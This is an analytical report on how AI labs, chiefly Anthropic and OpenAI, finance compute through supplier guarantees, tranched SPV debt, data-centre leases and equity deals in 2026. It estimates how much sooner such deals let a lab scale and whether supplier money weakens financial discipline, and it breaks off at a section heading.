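Suppose Anthropic defaults just after the last delivery, when the SPV still owes the full $34.5bn, and Broadcom arranges a sale. The table leaves out selling costs, unpaid interest and anything the SPV might recover from Anthropic.

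| Chips sell for | Equity loses | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 lenders lose | A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | $0.8bn | $2.5bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $20bn | $0.8bn | $4.5bn | $10bn | $0 | $0 |
| $10bn | $0.8bn | $4.5bn | $20bn | $0 | $0 |
| Nothing | $0.8bn | $4.5bn | $29bn | $0.2bn | $0.8bn |

The last row assumes that A1 and A2 lenders share the remaining $1bn loss in proportion to what they lent.

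The B lenders lose everything if the chips sell for less than $30bn, about 85% of what the investors put in. Below that price, Broadcom bears almost every further dollar of loss. The senior lenders rely mostly on Broadcom's ability to pay, and the B lenders on Anthropic's.

A later default would usually cost Broadcom less. Suppose Anthropic defaults two years after the last delivery, when the SPV has repaid $12bn of the senior debt and still owes $18bn. If the chips then sell for $10.5bn, about 30% of their original cost, Broadcom pays the remaining $7.5bn. A later default would cost Broadcom more than an earlier one if the chips lost value faster than the SPV repaid the debt.

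The resale price would also depend on why Anthropic failed. If its customers had moved to a rival, the rival might want the chips, but if demand for AI had slumped, many companies would be selling chips and few would be buying. Broadcom's worst losses would therefore tend to come when its own sales were falling. In either case, TPUs probably have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's chips, since most data centres do not use them. In an April filing, Broadcom described Anthropic's use of the capacity as "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

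### Google's support for the data centres

Some of Anthropic's chips will go into data centres that it rents through Fluidstack, a company that develops and runs them. Epoch AI traced debt at five sites. At each one, a separate project company borrows money, builds the data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, which charges Anthropic. Google has promised lenders some protection if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

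| Site | Sponsor | Capacity for computing equipment | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.200bn | $8.5m |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733bn | $8.4m |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.300bn | $7.7m |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.250bn | $13.3m |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.700bn | $13.3m |
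| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.183bn | $10.6m |

The last column is a ratio, so its higher figures could reflect more expensive buildings or sponsors that put in less of their own money.

At Lake Mariner, Google's support begins only when Fluidstack's lease does. Before that, the lenders rely on TeraWulf, which has promised to pay for finishing the buildings. If Fluidstack then defaults on the lease, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. A supplier has therefore taken equity in a lab's landlord, rather than in the lab itself, for helping the lab get compute.

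The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 chip debt, even though Google supports it. Epoch AI thinks lenders are charging more because construction could be delayed and Google's support has conditions. Epoch AI can't estimate what that support is worth because the project has no similar unsupported debt to compare.

Buildings probably make better collateral than chips, since another tenant could install new chips and use the same power connection. But buildings take longer to pay off. Fluidstack's first lease at Lake Mariner lasts ten years, while Anthropic's chip leases last five, so the lenders need Anthropic or somebody else to want the space after the first chips are out of date.

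Some guarantors are harder to identify. TeraWulf has disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky, worth about $19bn. It expects "an investment-grade credit" to support the payments but did not name the company behind that credit. Anthropic has itself guaranteed up to $500m of a US data-centre provider's contract to buy power.

If Anthropic failed, Google might have to cover Fluidstack's rent while losing a large cloud customer and much of the value of its roughly 14% stake in Anthropic. An analyst who looks at each deal separately will underestimate how much a single default could cost a supplier.

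### The $63bn deal of October 2026

In August, Broadcom was in talks to raise more than $60bn for chips for Anthropic and others, with Apollo and Blackstone involved, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026). When the deal came on 26 October, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley were arranging the senior debt, and Apollo was not among the lead lenders. The chips will have a combined capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, and deliveries start in 2027.

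The structure is similar to the June deal's, with a new SPV. The senior lenders have the first claim on the chips (a "first lien"), and the junior lenders have the second. Two unnamed sources quoted in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story, put the senior debt at about $43.5bn, or 69% of the total, which leaves about $19.5bn of junior debt.

Other reports give slightly different amounts. 董, in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, puts the senior loans at about $42bn and the junior debt at about $18bn, with Blackstone providing half of the latter. These add up to $60bn rather than $63bn. (The $42bn of bank loans is separate from Broadcom's $42bn of notes.)

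Broadcom and the lenders described Blackstone as the only provider of the "committed portion" of the junior debt. If Blackstone has promised $9bn, another $9bn to $10.5bn of that debt may still have needed a lender on the day of the announcement.

#### What Broadcom promised

Broadcom's "residual value support" might sound like insurance against old chips losing value, but in practice it works much like the June guarantee. Broadcom filed a notice of the obligation with US regulators on 27 October, under a heading that covers new debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). Bloomberg, as summarised by 董, took the formula from a Broadcom filing that week. If Anthropic defaults, the most Broadcom must pay is:

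72.5% of the outstanding lease amount − the value from selling the racks

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the outstanding lease amount is $40bn. Broadcom has guaranteed the senior lenders' side 72.5% of that, or $29bn. If the racks sell for $15bn, Broadcom pays the other $14bn and the junior lenders get nothing. If the racks sell for $32bn, Broadcom pays nothing and the junior lenders share the $3bn left after the senior lenders' side gets its $29bn. This assumes that the senior debt falls in proportion to the lease amount. If the SPV repaid it more slowly, the senior lenders could lose money too.

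The formula fits the reported size of the senior debt, since 72.5% of $60bn is $43.5bn. Broadcom considers it unlikely that it will have to pay.

#### Why some banks hesitated

The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 October that the deal had nearly fallen through. According to 董's summary, some of the banks had considered leaving in the preceding weeks because interest rates had risen, AI looked riskier and they did not think the deal paid enough. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, spent the last weekend negotiating with bank executives and agreed to a higher rate on the loans and stronger protection against losses. These details come from people familiar with the talks and do not appear in the companies' joint announcement.

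The banks hope to sell about $21bn of the debt as bonds, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. They have already promised a ceiling on the loan's interest rate, so if market rates rise well above it before the sale, they will have to sell the bonds at a loss or keep the loans. The banks bear this risk whether or not Anthropic pays its rent.

The banks also had little room for new loans after a year of heavy lending to AI projects, which had raised more than $455bn worldwide. The Journal reported that Apollo had still not sold part of the debt from the June deal to other investors. Apollo denied this and said it had finished selling the debt.

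### How the price moved during 2026

Lenders appear to have charged more for junior debt in October than in June. The B lenders in the June deal accepted 8.5%. On 19 October, Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* that Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return above 10% to join the new financing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a total return can include fees or a discount on the debt as well as interest. Blackstone may also have agreed to a different return a week later.

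The increase is more striking because less of the October debt is senior, which gives the junior lenders more protection. Suppose the chips in each deal sell for 80% of the SPV's debt. The June B lenders would recover nothing, because the senior lenders are repaid first and hold 87% of the debt. In October the senior share is only 69%, so the junior lenders would recover about 35% of their money. Other things being equal, they should have accepted a lower return than the B lenders, but Anthropic reportedly had to offer a higher one.

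Several things could explain this. General interest rates had risen, the new deal needed more than four times as much junior debt, and lenders may have come to think worse of AI companies. These reports don't show how much each contributed, though the first two would raise the price even if lenders trusted Anthropic as much as before.

The price of senior debt also rose in the final talks, but no reported figure shows by how much. The bond sale planned for early 2027 should give a better measure of the market price, because investors who did not arrange the deal will set it. In August, before any of this happened, Epoch AI published its view that finance is unlikely to be the near-term limit.

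Still, lenders did agree to the deal. Unguaranteed junior debt would rise from $4.5bn in June to about $19.5bn in October if the SPV finds lenders for all of it. Lenders were charging more, but they were apparently willing to take much more direct exposure to Anthropic.

### How much a supplier can guarantee

A guarantee protects lenders only if the guarantor can pay. Broadcom's two guarantees are capped at a combined $72.5bn or so. Broadcom (2026) reported $19.6bn of cash and $66.7bn of debt at 3 May, and $18.8bn of operating cash flow over six months. At that rate, paying both guarantees in full would take almost two years of operating cash flow. Broadcom might also be holding up to $42bn of notes from the same customer whose failure triggered the guarantees.

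The exposure at any one time will be lower, because the first guarantee should start to shrink as Anthropic pays rent, while the second is still growing. The chips will presumably also be worth something. Even so, Campbell and Pau described the June guarantee as a bigger gamble for Broadcom than similar deals were for Nvidia, which has more money. The credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short period. Broadcom has told investors that it may need to raise money to support its guarantees and might not get acceptable terms.

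These limits matter because Broadcom wants to do far more. In June, Apollo (2026) announced that the three firms aimed to support more than 20 gigawatts of compute through 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the June deal's price of roughly $35bn a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $700bn. If Broadcom guaranteed 69% of that, as it did in October, its guarantees would total more than $480bn. The SPVs would repay some of the early debt before borrowing the rest, but lenders still seem unlikely to accept Broadcom's guarantee for anything close to that amount.

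Lenders would then have to bear more of the loss themselves, or find other guarantors. Nvidia is trying the first approach. In August it announced a plan with six finance firms to bring in more than $500bn of outside money for compute (황, 2026, *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*). The firms would judge the value of the equipment independently, whereas Broadcom takes on part of its lenders' risk.

Smaller borrowers may find it hard to raise money on those terms. In October, Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300m of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips. Fund managers quoted by the Journal said the bank had roughly doubled the yield it was offering and still found few buyers.

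## How to estimate how much sooner a lab can scale

Guarantees, notes and share sales to suppliers all let a lab order compute before its own earnings would cover the bill. An analyst can estimate how much sooner the compute arrives in four steps:

1. Turn the announced dollars into capacity, with a delivery date for each part.
2. Subtract the capacity that the lab could have bought with cash by the same dates.
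3. Divide the rest between training new models and serving customers.
4. Convert the gain into months, using the rate at which frontier compute is growing.

Converting the gain into months is simple arithmetic, but estimating what the lab could have bought with cash is much harder because nobody can observe what it would have done without the deal.

### Dollars into gigawatts, with dates

How many gigawatts an investment buys depends on whether the lab builds the compute or rents it. Building a gigawatt costs about $38bn up front, but a lab that rents pays for a year at a time. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it averaged about 1.25 gigawatts, OpenAI's $16bn cloud bill for 2025 implies a rental price of roughly $13bn per gigawatt for the year. At these prices, the $5bn that Amazon invested in Anthropic in April 2026 would rent about 0.4 gigawatts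 for a year or build about 0.13 gigawatts.

Delivery dates often reduce the estimate for a deal more than the conversion does. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to spend up to $105bn to support a data-centre campus in Ohio, where OpenAI has secured up to roughly 8 gigawatts. Only the first 800 megawatts should be running by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). An analyst can count that tenth of the capacity for 2028 and should leave out the rest until it has delivery dates. Similarly, about a quarter of the future compute spending that Forlini found in Anthropic's prospectus pays for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

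It is easy to count the same compute twice. Anthropic's June deal pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, and the debt at the five Fluidstack sites pays for 1.4 gigawatts of buildings to house such systems. Together these come to more than 2.4 gigawatts, but that total counts much of the capacity twice.

### What the lab could have bought with cash

The estimate should compare the lab with a cash-only version of itself, which has the same customers but gets no investment, credit or guarantees from its suppliers. The cash-only lab can still sell shares to outside investors, borrow on its own credit and spend its revenue. If it could have bought the same chips at the same time, the supplier deal did not help the lab scale sooner, however large the deal was.

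A lab's bank balance is only a starting point for this estimate. It may include money from suppliers, which a cash-only lab would not have, and money from outside investors who bought shares partly because a supplier had promised the lab compute. But a lab with generous suppliers has less reason to look for money elsewhere, so it could probably have raised more than it did. A range is therefore a better estimate than a single number.

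A hypothetical lab has 2 gigawatts running and announces a three-year supplier deal for 3 more. The deal delivers 1 gigawatt in the first year, when the lab could otherwise have rented 0.6 gigawatts with cash. At the end of that year, the lab has 3 gigawatts instead of 2.6, or 1.15 times as much. Someone who read only the announcement would compare 5 gigawatts with 2 and conclude that the deal had multiplied the lab's compute by 2.5.

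### Training or serving

Extra compute speeds up model development only if the lab uses it for that. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took about 27% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense, which leaves up to 73% for research and training. Kahn puts research and development compute at $9.7bn for the same period, but that is more than the company's whole compute bill, so the figure probably includes other research costs such as salaries. Epoch AI estimates that research and training took about 60% in 2025.

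These averages could be a poor guide to how a lab uses its next gigawatt. *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, from The Information, describes Anthropic scrambling for capacity in 2026 because it hadn't expected so much demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork. A lab that buys capacity for that reason probably uses most of it to serve customers.

The invented lab might use 60% of its 2.6 gigawatts, or 1.56 gigawatts, for research and training. If half of the extra 0.4 gigawatts also goes to research and training, the total rises to 1.76 gigawatts, or 1.13 times as much. If all of the extra goes to customers, the lab gains no training time directly, but it gains revenue that can pay for more training later, so a one-year estimate may miss part of the benefit.

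### From a multiple to months

The formula for the last step is:

time gained (in years) = ln(m) / ln(g)

Here m is the lab's compute with the deal divided by its compute without the deal on the same date. Frontier compute grows by a factor of g each year, so g = 3 means that it triples, and ln is the natural logarithm.

If a lab's compute grows by a factor of g every year, it will have g^t times as much after t years. A deal that multiplies its compute by m today gives it the compute it would otherwise have reached when g^t = m, so the lab gains t = ln(m) / ln(g) years. For example, if a deal doubles a lab's compute while frontier compute triples each year, the lab gains ln(2) / ln(3) = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

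The table gives the months gained for other values.

| Multiple of compute (m) | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.25 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 9.5 |

At g = 3, the hypothetical lab's multiple of 1.13 lets it scale about 1.3 months sooner. The multiple of 2.5 from the announcement would have let it scale 10 months sooner.

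Current growth estimates span the full range of rates in the table. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) assumes that the compute used for frontier training runs grows about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown four to five times a year in the past, but has little data on the leading labs' models after early 2025.

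Using the growth of electric power for g overstates how much sooner a lab can scale, because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in each of those two years, while its computing power quadrupled. An analyst who used the power figure would estimate that doubling OpenAI's compute let it scale 7.6 months sooner, when the gain was about 6 months.

The formula also assumes that the lab would otherwise have kept pace with the frontier. A lab that was falling behind would have taken longer to reach the same level without a deal, so the deal saves it more time than the formula gives. The formula gives a lead in compute, which may not produce an equal lead in model quality.

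### How Nvidia's $100bn became $30bn

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent with OpenAI, setting out what the two companies planned to agree (NVIDIA, 2025). OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, the first in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia would invest up to $100bn "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed".

OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts. Adding 10 more would multiply its capacity by 6.3, which is about 20 months of growth at g = 3. But only one of the ten gigawatts had a date, and the investment of $10bn per gigawatt would cover only about a quarter of the up-front cost. OpenAI or its partners would have had to find the other $28bn per gigawatt.

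Some forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia's first $10bn had added a quarter of a gigawatt to bring the total to 5.5, OpenAI would have reached that total about two weeks sooner than without the money. If the whole first gigawatt had depended on Nvidia's money, OpenAI would have gained 2.2 months. Both figures assume that OpenAI could not have raised the money from anyone else.

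Nvidia and OpenAI never completed the deal in that form. Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*, reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in December that the companies still had no definitive agreement. Nvidia had also left the deal out of its sales outlook. Analysts had estimated that the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500bn of revenue, and Nvidia's shares had risen 4% on the original news.

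At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled. According to its unnamed sources, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had privately stressed that the plan was not binding and had criticised a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business approach (as summarised by Fortune, 2026). The Journal also reported that the talks had never got past the early stages (as summarised by The Decoder, 2026). Huang said that Nvidia would still invest, though far less than $100bn.

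The replacement took a few more weeks. On 3 February, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Nears Deal to Invest $20 Billion in OpenAI Round* (2026) reported that Nvidia was close to a deal. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that it was still "finalizing" an agreement and might not complete one, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia ended up with a $30bn equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). A planned Nvidia guarantee for OpenAI also shrank, from $250bn to under $120bn, according to Dina's *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026).

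The smaller investment may have helped OpenAI sooner. Under the letter of intent, Nvidia would not have put in $30bn until OpenAI had deployed about three gigawatts. If Nvidia paid for its stake at once, OpenAI had $30bn in the first half of 2026, enough to rent about 2.3 gigawatts for a year at its 2025 costs. It would have had to find that capacity elsewhere, because the Vera Rubin chips Nvidia had promised for the first gigawatt were only entering production in June and due to reach OpenAI in the autumn.

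How much sooner the $30bn let OpenAI scale depends on who else would have invested. OpenAI was trying to raise up to $100bn in that round, and Amazon was discussing an investment of up to $50bn. But Amazon also supplies compute, so if OpenAI had paid for compute only in cash, it would have had to do without both the $30bn and Amazon's money.

### When money was Anthropic's limit, and when it wasn't

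Supplier money probably gained Anthropic the most time in its early years. Its compute spending rose from $433m in 2023 to about $6.8bn in 2025, or about $9bn over the three years if the growth was smooth. Anthropic received $8bn from Amazon in convertible notes over the same period.

How much time Amazon's money gained Anthropic depends almost entirely on how much of it other investors would have replaced. If they had replaced none, Anthropic could have bought only about $1bn of compute, so Amazon's money multiplied its compute by 9. At g = 4, about OpenAI's growth rate, that is a gain of 19 months. The gain falls to about five months if they had replaced half, and to about two if they had replaced three-quarters. The 19-month figure is not realistic, because other investors were buying Anthropic's shares in those years and Anthropic could have cut other spending. A gain of a few months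 seems plausible.

Capital still looked like a serious limit in November 2025. Anthropic announced a $50bn building programme that month, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9bn. At that rate, paying for the programme would have taken all of its revenue for more than five years.

That changed quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $30bn by the end of March 2026 and passed $47bn in May, when it also raised $65bn. Tully found $122bn of cash and short-term investments in the October prospectus. Subtracting the $65bn leaves about $57bn before the May round, so by the spring Anthropic could have paid for the whole programme in cash, with little left over.

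Mowshowitz gives a higher total of $131bn, but some of it came from suppliers, including $18bn from Amazon and perhaps the $10bn that Nvidia had planned to invest. Without those two investments, Anthropic would still have had more than $100bn, although a full estimate would also subtract Google's investments. The public offering in November should have taken the total to around $200bn.

In 2026 Anthropic seemed to have plenty of money but too few chips. It agreed to buy $10bn of computing from Volta Infra, a seven-month-old startup, according to *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026). It also rents computing from SpaceX for up to $15bn a year. That rental covers part of one site and all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

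OpenAI spent about the same amount in 2025 on compute averaging roughly a million H100s. If all of Anthropic's rent were for Colossus 1, it would be paying more than three times as much per chip as OpenAI did. The true difference is smaller because the rent also covers part of the second site, but Epoch AI still suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. A lab short of cash would be unlikely to pay one.

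#### What the 2026 deals gained

The same procedure applies to the June and October chip deals. Some forecasters expected Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. If that capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 in 2027, Anthropic will have about 14 gigawatts at the end of that year. The two deals pay for about 2.5 gigawatts of chips. Even if all of those chips are running by then and Anthropic could not have bought any of them without the deals, the multiple is 14 / 11.5, or 1.22, and the gain at g = 3 is about two months.

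Anthropic could have paid for the $34.5bn June deal with its own cash, so the estimate counts only the 1.5 gigawatts from October. That gives a multiple of 1.12 and a gain of at most five weeks. Paying another $63bn for the October capacity would have used up most of Anthropic's money just as its other commitments were growing, so it might have bought less of that capacity. The estimate leaves out later years, when supplier guarantees may matter more.

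A chip shortage in 2026 may partly result from an earlier lack of capital. Suppliers need a year or more to deliver new capacity, so a lab that cannot afford to place orders in 2025 will be short of chips in 2026 or 2027, even if it has plenty of money by then. Anthropic's shortage probably had several causes, including its own cautious forecasts, but limited capital in earlier years may have contributed. A supplier deal is therefore most useful well before the shortage it relieves.

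### Chips, memory and power

However a lab pays, it can't get chips that haven't been made. Memory is a particular problem because it makes up roughly 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Matsuoka. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by around 90% in the first quarter of 2026, even as manufacturers moved most of their production to the kinds that AI servers use. New factories will not add much supply until 2027 or 2028, and leaders at SK Hynix, one of the three main manufacturers, have warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

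The electricity supply is also slow to expand. Nvidia told investors in late 2025 that its customers needed "data center capacity, energy, and capital" to deploy its systems, and said that expanding the power supply takes years, as Roytburg reported. Nvidia itself has to order parts more than a year ahead, often under contracts it cannot cancel.

A lab can save some of this time by paying for sites that other companies have already prepared, as long as such sites are still available. Epoch AI points out that a site with permits and a large power connection is worth far more than an empty field. Anthropic and Fluidstack could build at five sites at once by using several developers.

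A single lab can also outbid other users for chips, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five years.

After that, frontier compute could grow only about as fast as total production. For fourfold growth to continue, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1tn in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

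If frontier growth slows, an early lead in compute puts a lab further ahead in time. Doubling a lab's compute would gain it about 20 months at g = 1.5, compared with 7.6 months at g = 3. A deal that gives a lab priority for scarce chips could then matter much more than it does today. But those chips would mainly come from other buyers, so the frontier as a whole would gain much less than the lab.

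### Will finance become the limit soon?

Epoch AI argues that finance is unlikely to hold back frontier compute in the near term. It bases this on the $49.7bn of debt behind the programme Anthropic announced in November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was still small. Lenders provided almost the whole cost, and Anthropic only had to promise regular payments. Epoch AI expects other labs won't have to raise the full cost of their compute either.

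It also expects borrowing to get easier. Fast revenue growth lets labs promise larger payments, and OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25bn by February 2026. The first deals gave lenders standard contracts and market prices, and as the payments come in, lenders will also see how such debt performs. More of them should then be willing to lend, on better terms.

The evidence best supports the claim that lenders will finance a successful lab that has strong suppliers behind it. Of the $49.7bn, only $4.5bn, or 9%, had no support from Broadcom or Google. Epoch AI acknowledges this condition, which matters a great deal in a comparison with a cash-only lab because that lab would have no guarantees. The figures don't rule out that capital would have been a tight limit without the suppliers' support.

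Anthropic is also an unusually favourable case. Its annualised revenue grew more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026. The $34.5bn chip deal closed in June, after annualised revenue had passed $47bn. The lenders had presumably started talks when Anthropic was smaller, but they did not have to commit until they had seen the growth. This weakens one of Epoch AI's reasons for considering the debt a good test, which is that lenders assembled much of it before the surge. The $15.2bn of data-centre debt is the better test, but Google supported all of it.

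Lambda's trouble selling $300m of bonds in October suggests that less successful borrowers have had a harder time. A study of one lab that got funding can't show how many others scaled back their plans because they didn't. For Anthropic, though, the October deal further supports Epoch AI's view, since it could bring in about $19.5bn of junior debt with no guarantee.

Epoch AI's forecast for larger programmes depends on revenue continuing to grow. Anthropic's rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8bn. That was slower than before, but a year at that rate would still more than quadruple revenue. Matsuoka estimates that new data centres across the industry can earn back their cost only if demand for tokens (the small pieces of text that models process and labs charge for) roughly doubles every year for four years. If model efficiency improves more slowly than Matsuoka assumes, each token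 would need more hardware, so demand would need to grow only about 1.6-fold a year.

Matsuoka considers capacity due in 2028 and 2029 the most exposed to a slowdown, and companies are making the final decisions to build it now. A slowdown would hurt suppliers as well as labs, so guarantees would be hardest to get when labs most needed them. Capital could then become the limit again, even for a lab in Anthropic's position.

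## How to test whether supplier money weakens financial discipline

A limit on capital can be useful because it forces a lab to persuade people who could lose their money that its next order of chips is worth paying for. If suppliers will fund orders that other investors would turn down, the lab doesn't have to make as strong a case.

### Why a supplier might settle for less

An outside investor who pays P for shares needs a stake worth at least P to break even. If a supplier pays for shares with compute priced at P, and that capacity would otherwise sit idle, it breaks even with a stake worth cP, where c is the cost of providing the compute as a fraction of its price.

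If P = $10bn and c = 0.4, an outside investor needs a stake worth at least $10bn, while the supplier needs one worth at least $4bn. Suppose a young lab would be worth $6bn once it had the compute. No outsider would pay $10bn even for the whole company, but the supplier could take two-thirds of it and break even.

A round-trip investment works the same way. The supplier invests $10bn, gets it back as revenue and spends $4bn providing the compute. The hurdle can fall further when the lab commits to spend more than the supplier invests. In their April 2026 deal, for example, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25bn in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend at least $110bn on Amazon's cloud. If Amazon's costs were also 40% of its prices, $42bn of that spending would leave it with $25bn after costs. Amazon would then recover its investment even if the Anthropic shares became worthless, provided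 that it could not have won the $42bn without investing and had no other customer for the capacity.

A low hurdle doesn't have to lead to waste. In the first example, the supplier uses $4bn of resources to create a lab worth $6bn, which is a good use of idle chips. The bigger danger is that a supplier encourages a lab to waste other investors' money.

### What changes when chips are scarce

If another customer would have paid full price for the same compute, the supplier gives up a $10bn sale when it accepts shares. Its hurdle is then $10bn, the same as the outsider's. For cases in between:

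hurdle = cP + q(1 − c)P

Here q is the chance that the supplier could have sold the capacity elsewhere at full price. With P = $10bn and c = 0.4, the hurdle is $7bn when q is 0.5 and $9.4bn when q is 0.9.

In 2026, q was probably close to 1. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic told investors it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Anthropic also paid extra for capacity at short notice. A supplier with other customers waiting had little reason to accept a poor stake.

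But suppliers will deliver much of this compute years after signing, and nobody knows how scarce chips will be then. If demand slumps, a supplier will have chips it has already paid for, and running them will cost little more than power and staff. The fraction c might then fall from 0.4 to 0.1, lowering the hurdle to $1bn. A supplier would therefore have the most reason to prop up a weak customer in a slump, much as telecom equipment makers lent to their customers around 2000.

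### Soft budgets and hard debts

Two older theories make opposite predictions about supplier money. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint around 1980 to explain why state-owned firms in socialist economies kept overspending. Their managers had little reason to avoid losses because they expected the state to cover them.

A supplier can end up in the state's position. Suppose it has put $10bn into a lab that runs out of money. The supplier's stake will be worthless unless it provides another $3bn of compute, which would bring the stake back to $5bn. It should provide the compute, even though it will have spent $13bn on a stake worth $5bn. A lab that expects this has less reason to be careful with money from the start.

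Anthropic's suppliers would have strong motives to rescue it, given the value of Amazon's notes and the size of Broadcom's guarantees, but large backers have let other AI companies decline. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) followed 14 leading startups from early 2024, most of them well-funded model developers. Two years later, nine had stalled and been overtaken. Three of the ten best funded had gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a larger company or survived only in a much reduced form. Their backers had far less to lose than Anthropic's do, so this is only weak evidence about what would happen to Anthropic.

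The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to waste it, and that debt can discipline them by forcing them to pay the cash out or face bankruptcy. He thought this mattered less for fast-growing firms, which have to keep going back to investors for money.

These theories apply to a lab at different times. Equity reduces the pressure when the lab orders its compute, because the lab never has to repay shareholders. Other parts of the same deals add pressure later.

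| How the lab pays | Pressure when it orders | Pressure later |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold to outsiders | Must convince buyers who have nothing to sell it | None, until it needs more money |
| Shares given to a supplier | Must convince a supplier, whose hurdle may be lower | None, until it needs more compute |
| Notes with compounding interest | Low, since no cash leaves for years | A growing debt, unless the notes turn into shares |
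| Take-or-pay commitments | Must convince the supplier that it will be able to pay | Bills that arrive whether or not it has customers |

Broadcom's notes illustrate the delay. The debt keeps growing after the lab has used the chips, and perhaps replaced them. It will probably convert into shares if the lab has done well, but the lab will still owe it if it has done badly. Managers who look ahead will allow for this when they order chips, but the debt can't restrain overly optimistic managers until they have spent the money.

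### The claim that discipline disappears

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes the strongest published case against supplier money. It argues that an ordinary venture investor presses a company to keep its computing bill down, but when the investor is also the vendor, "that discipline disappears entirely". The vendor earns revenue from every dollar the company spends on compute and also gains from the higher valuation that heavy spending seems to justify. Later investors then take the vendor's valuation as their starting point.

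The earlier figures illustrate the first part of this argument. Suppose a lab wastes a dollar of other investors' money on compute from a supplier that owns 14% of the lab, which is roughly Google's stake in Anthropic. If the supplier has idle capacity and c is 0.4, it earns 60 cents of profit and loses 14 cents as an owner, for a net gain of 46 cents. It would have to own more than 60% of the lab before the waste hurt it. If the supplier has already sold all its capacity, it could have earned the same 60 cents from another customer, so it gains nothing from the waste and still loses 14 cents.

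So Grogan's argument is roughly right for suppliers with spare capacity, but probably not for the suppliers of 2026. Many of Anthropic's vendors own part of it. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic has promised at least $276.2bn to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and another $125.2bn for leases with Broadcom. Together these make up about 45% of its total spending commitments.

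Discipline would disappear entirely only if other investors also stopped judging the lab for themselves. Grogan's evidence that they have is the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $61.5bn in March 2025 to $380bn in February 2026, as Amazon became more involved. But Anthropic's revenue also grew, from $1.38bn in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96bn a year later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Labs' private valuations may partly reflect circular financing even where revenue growth is real, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026).

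Valuations alone can't separate the two explanations, but four other kinds of evidence can help: the price outsiders pay, the rates lenders charge, the conditions on suppliers' money, and revenue.

### Do outsiders invest at the same price?

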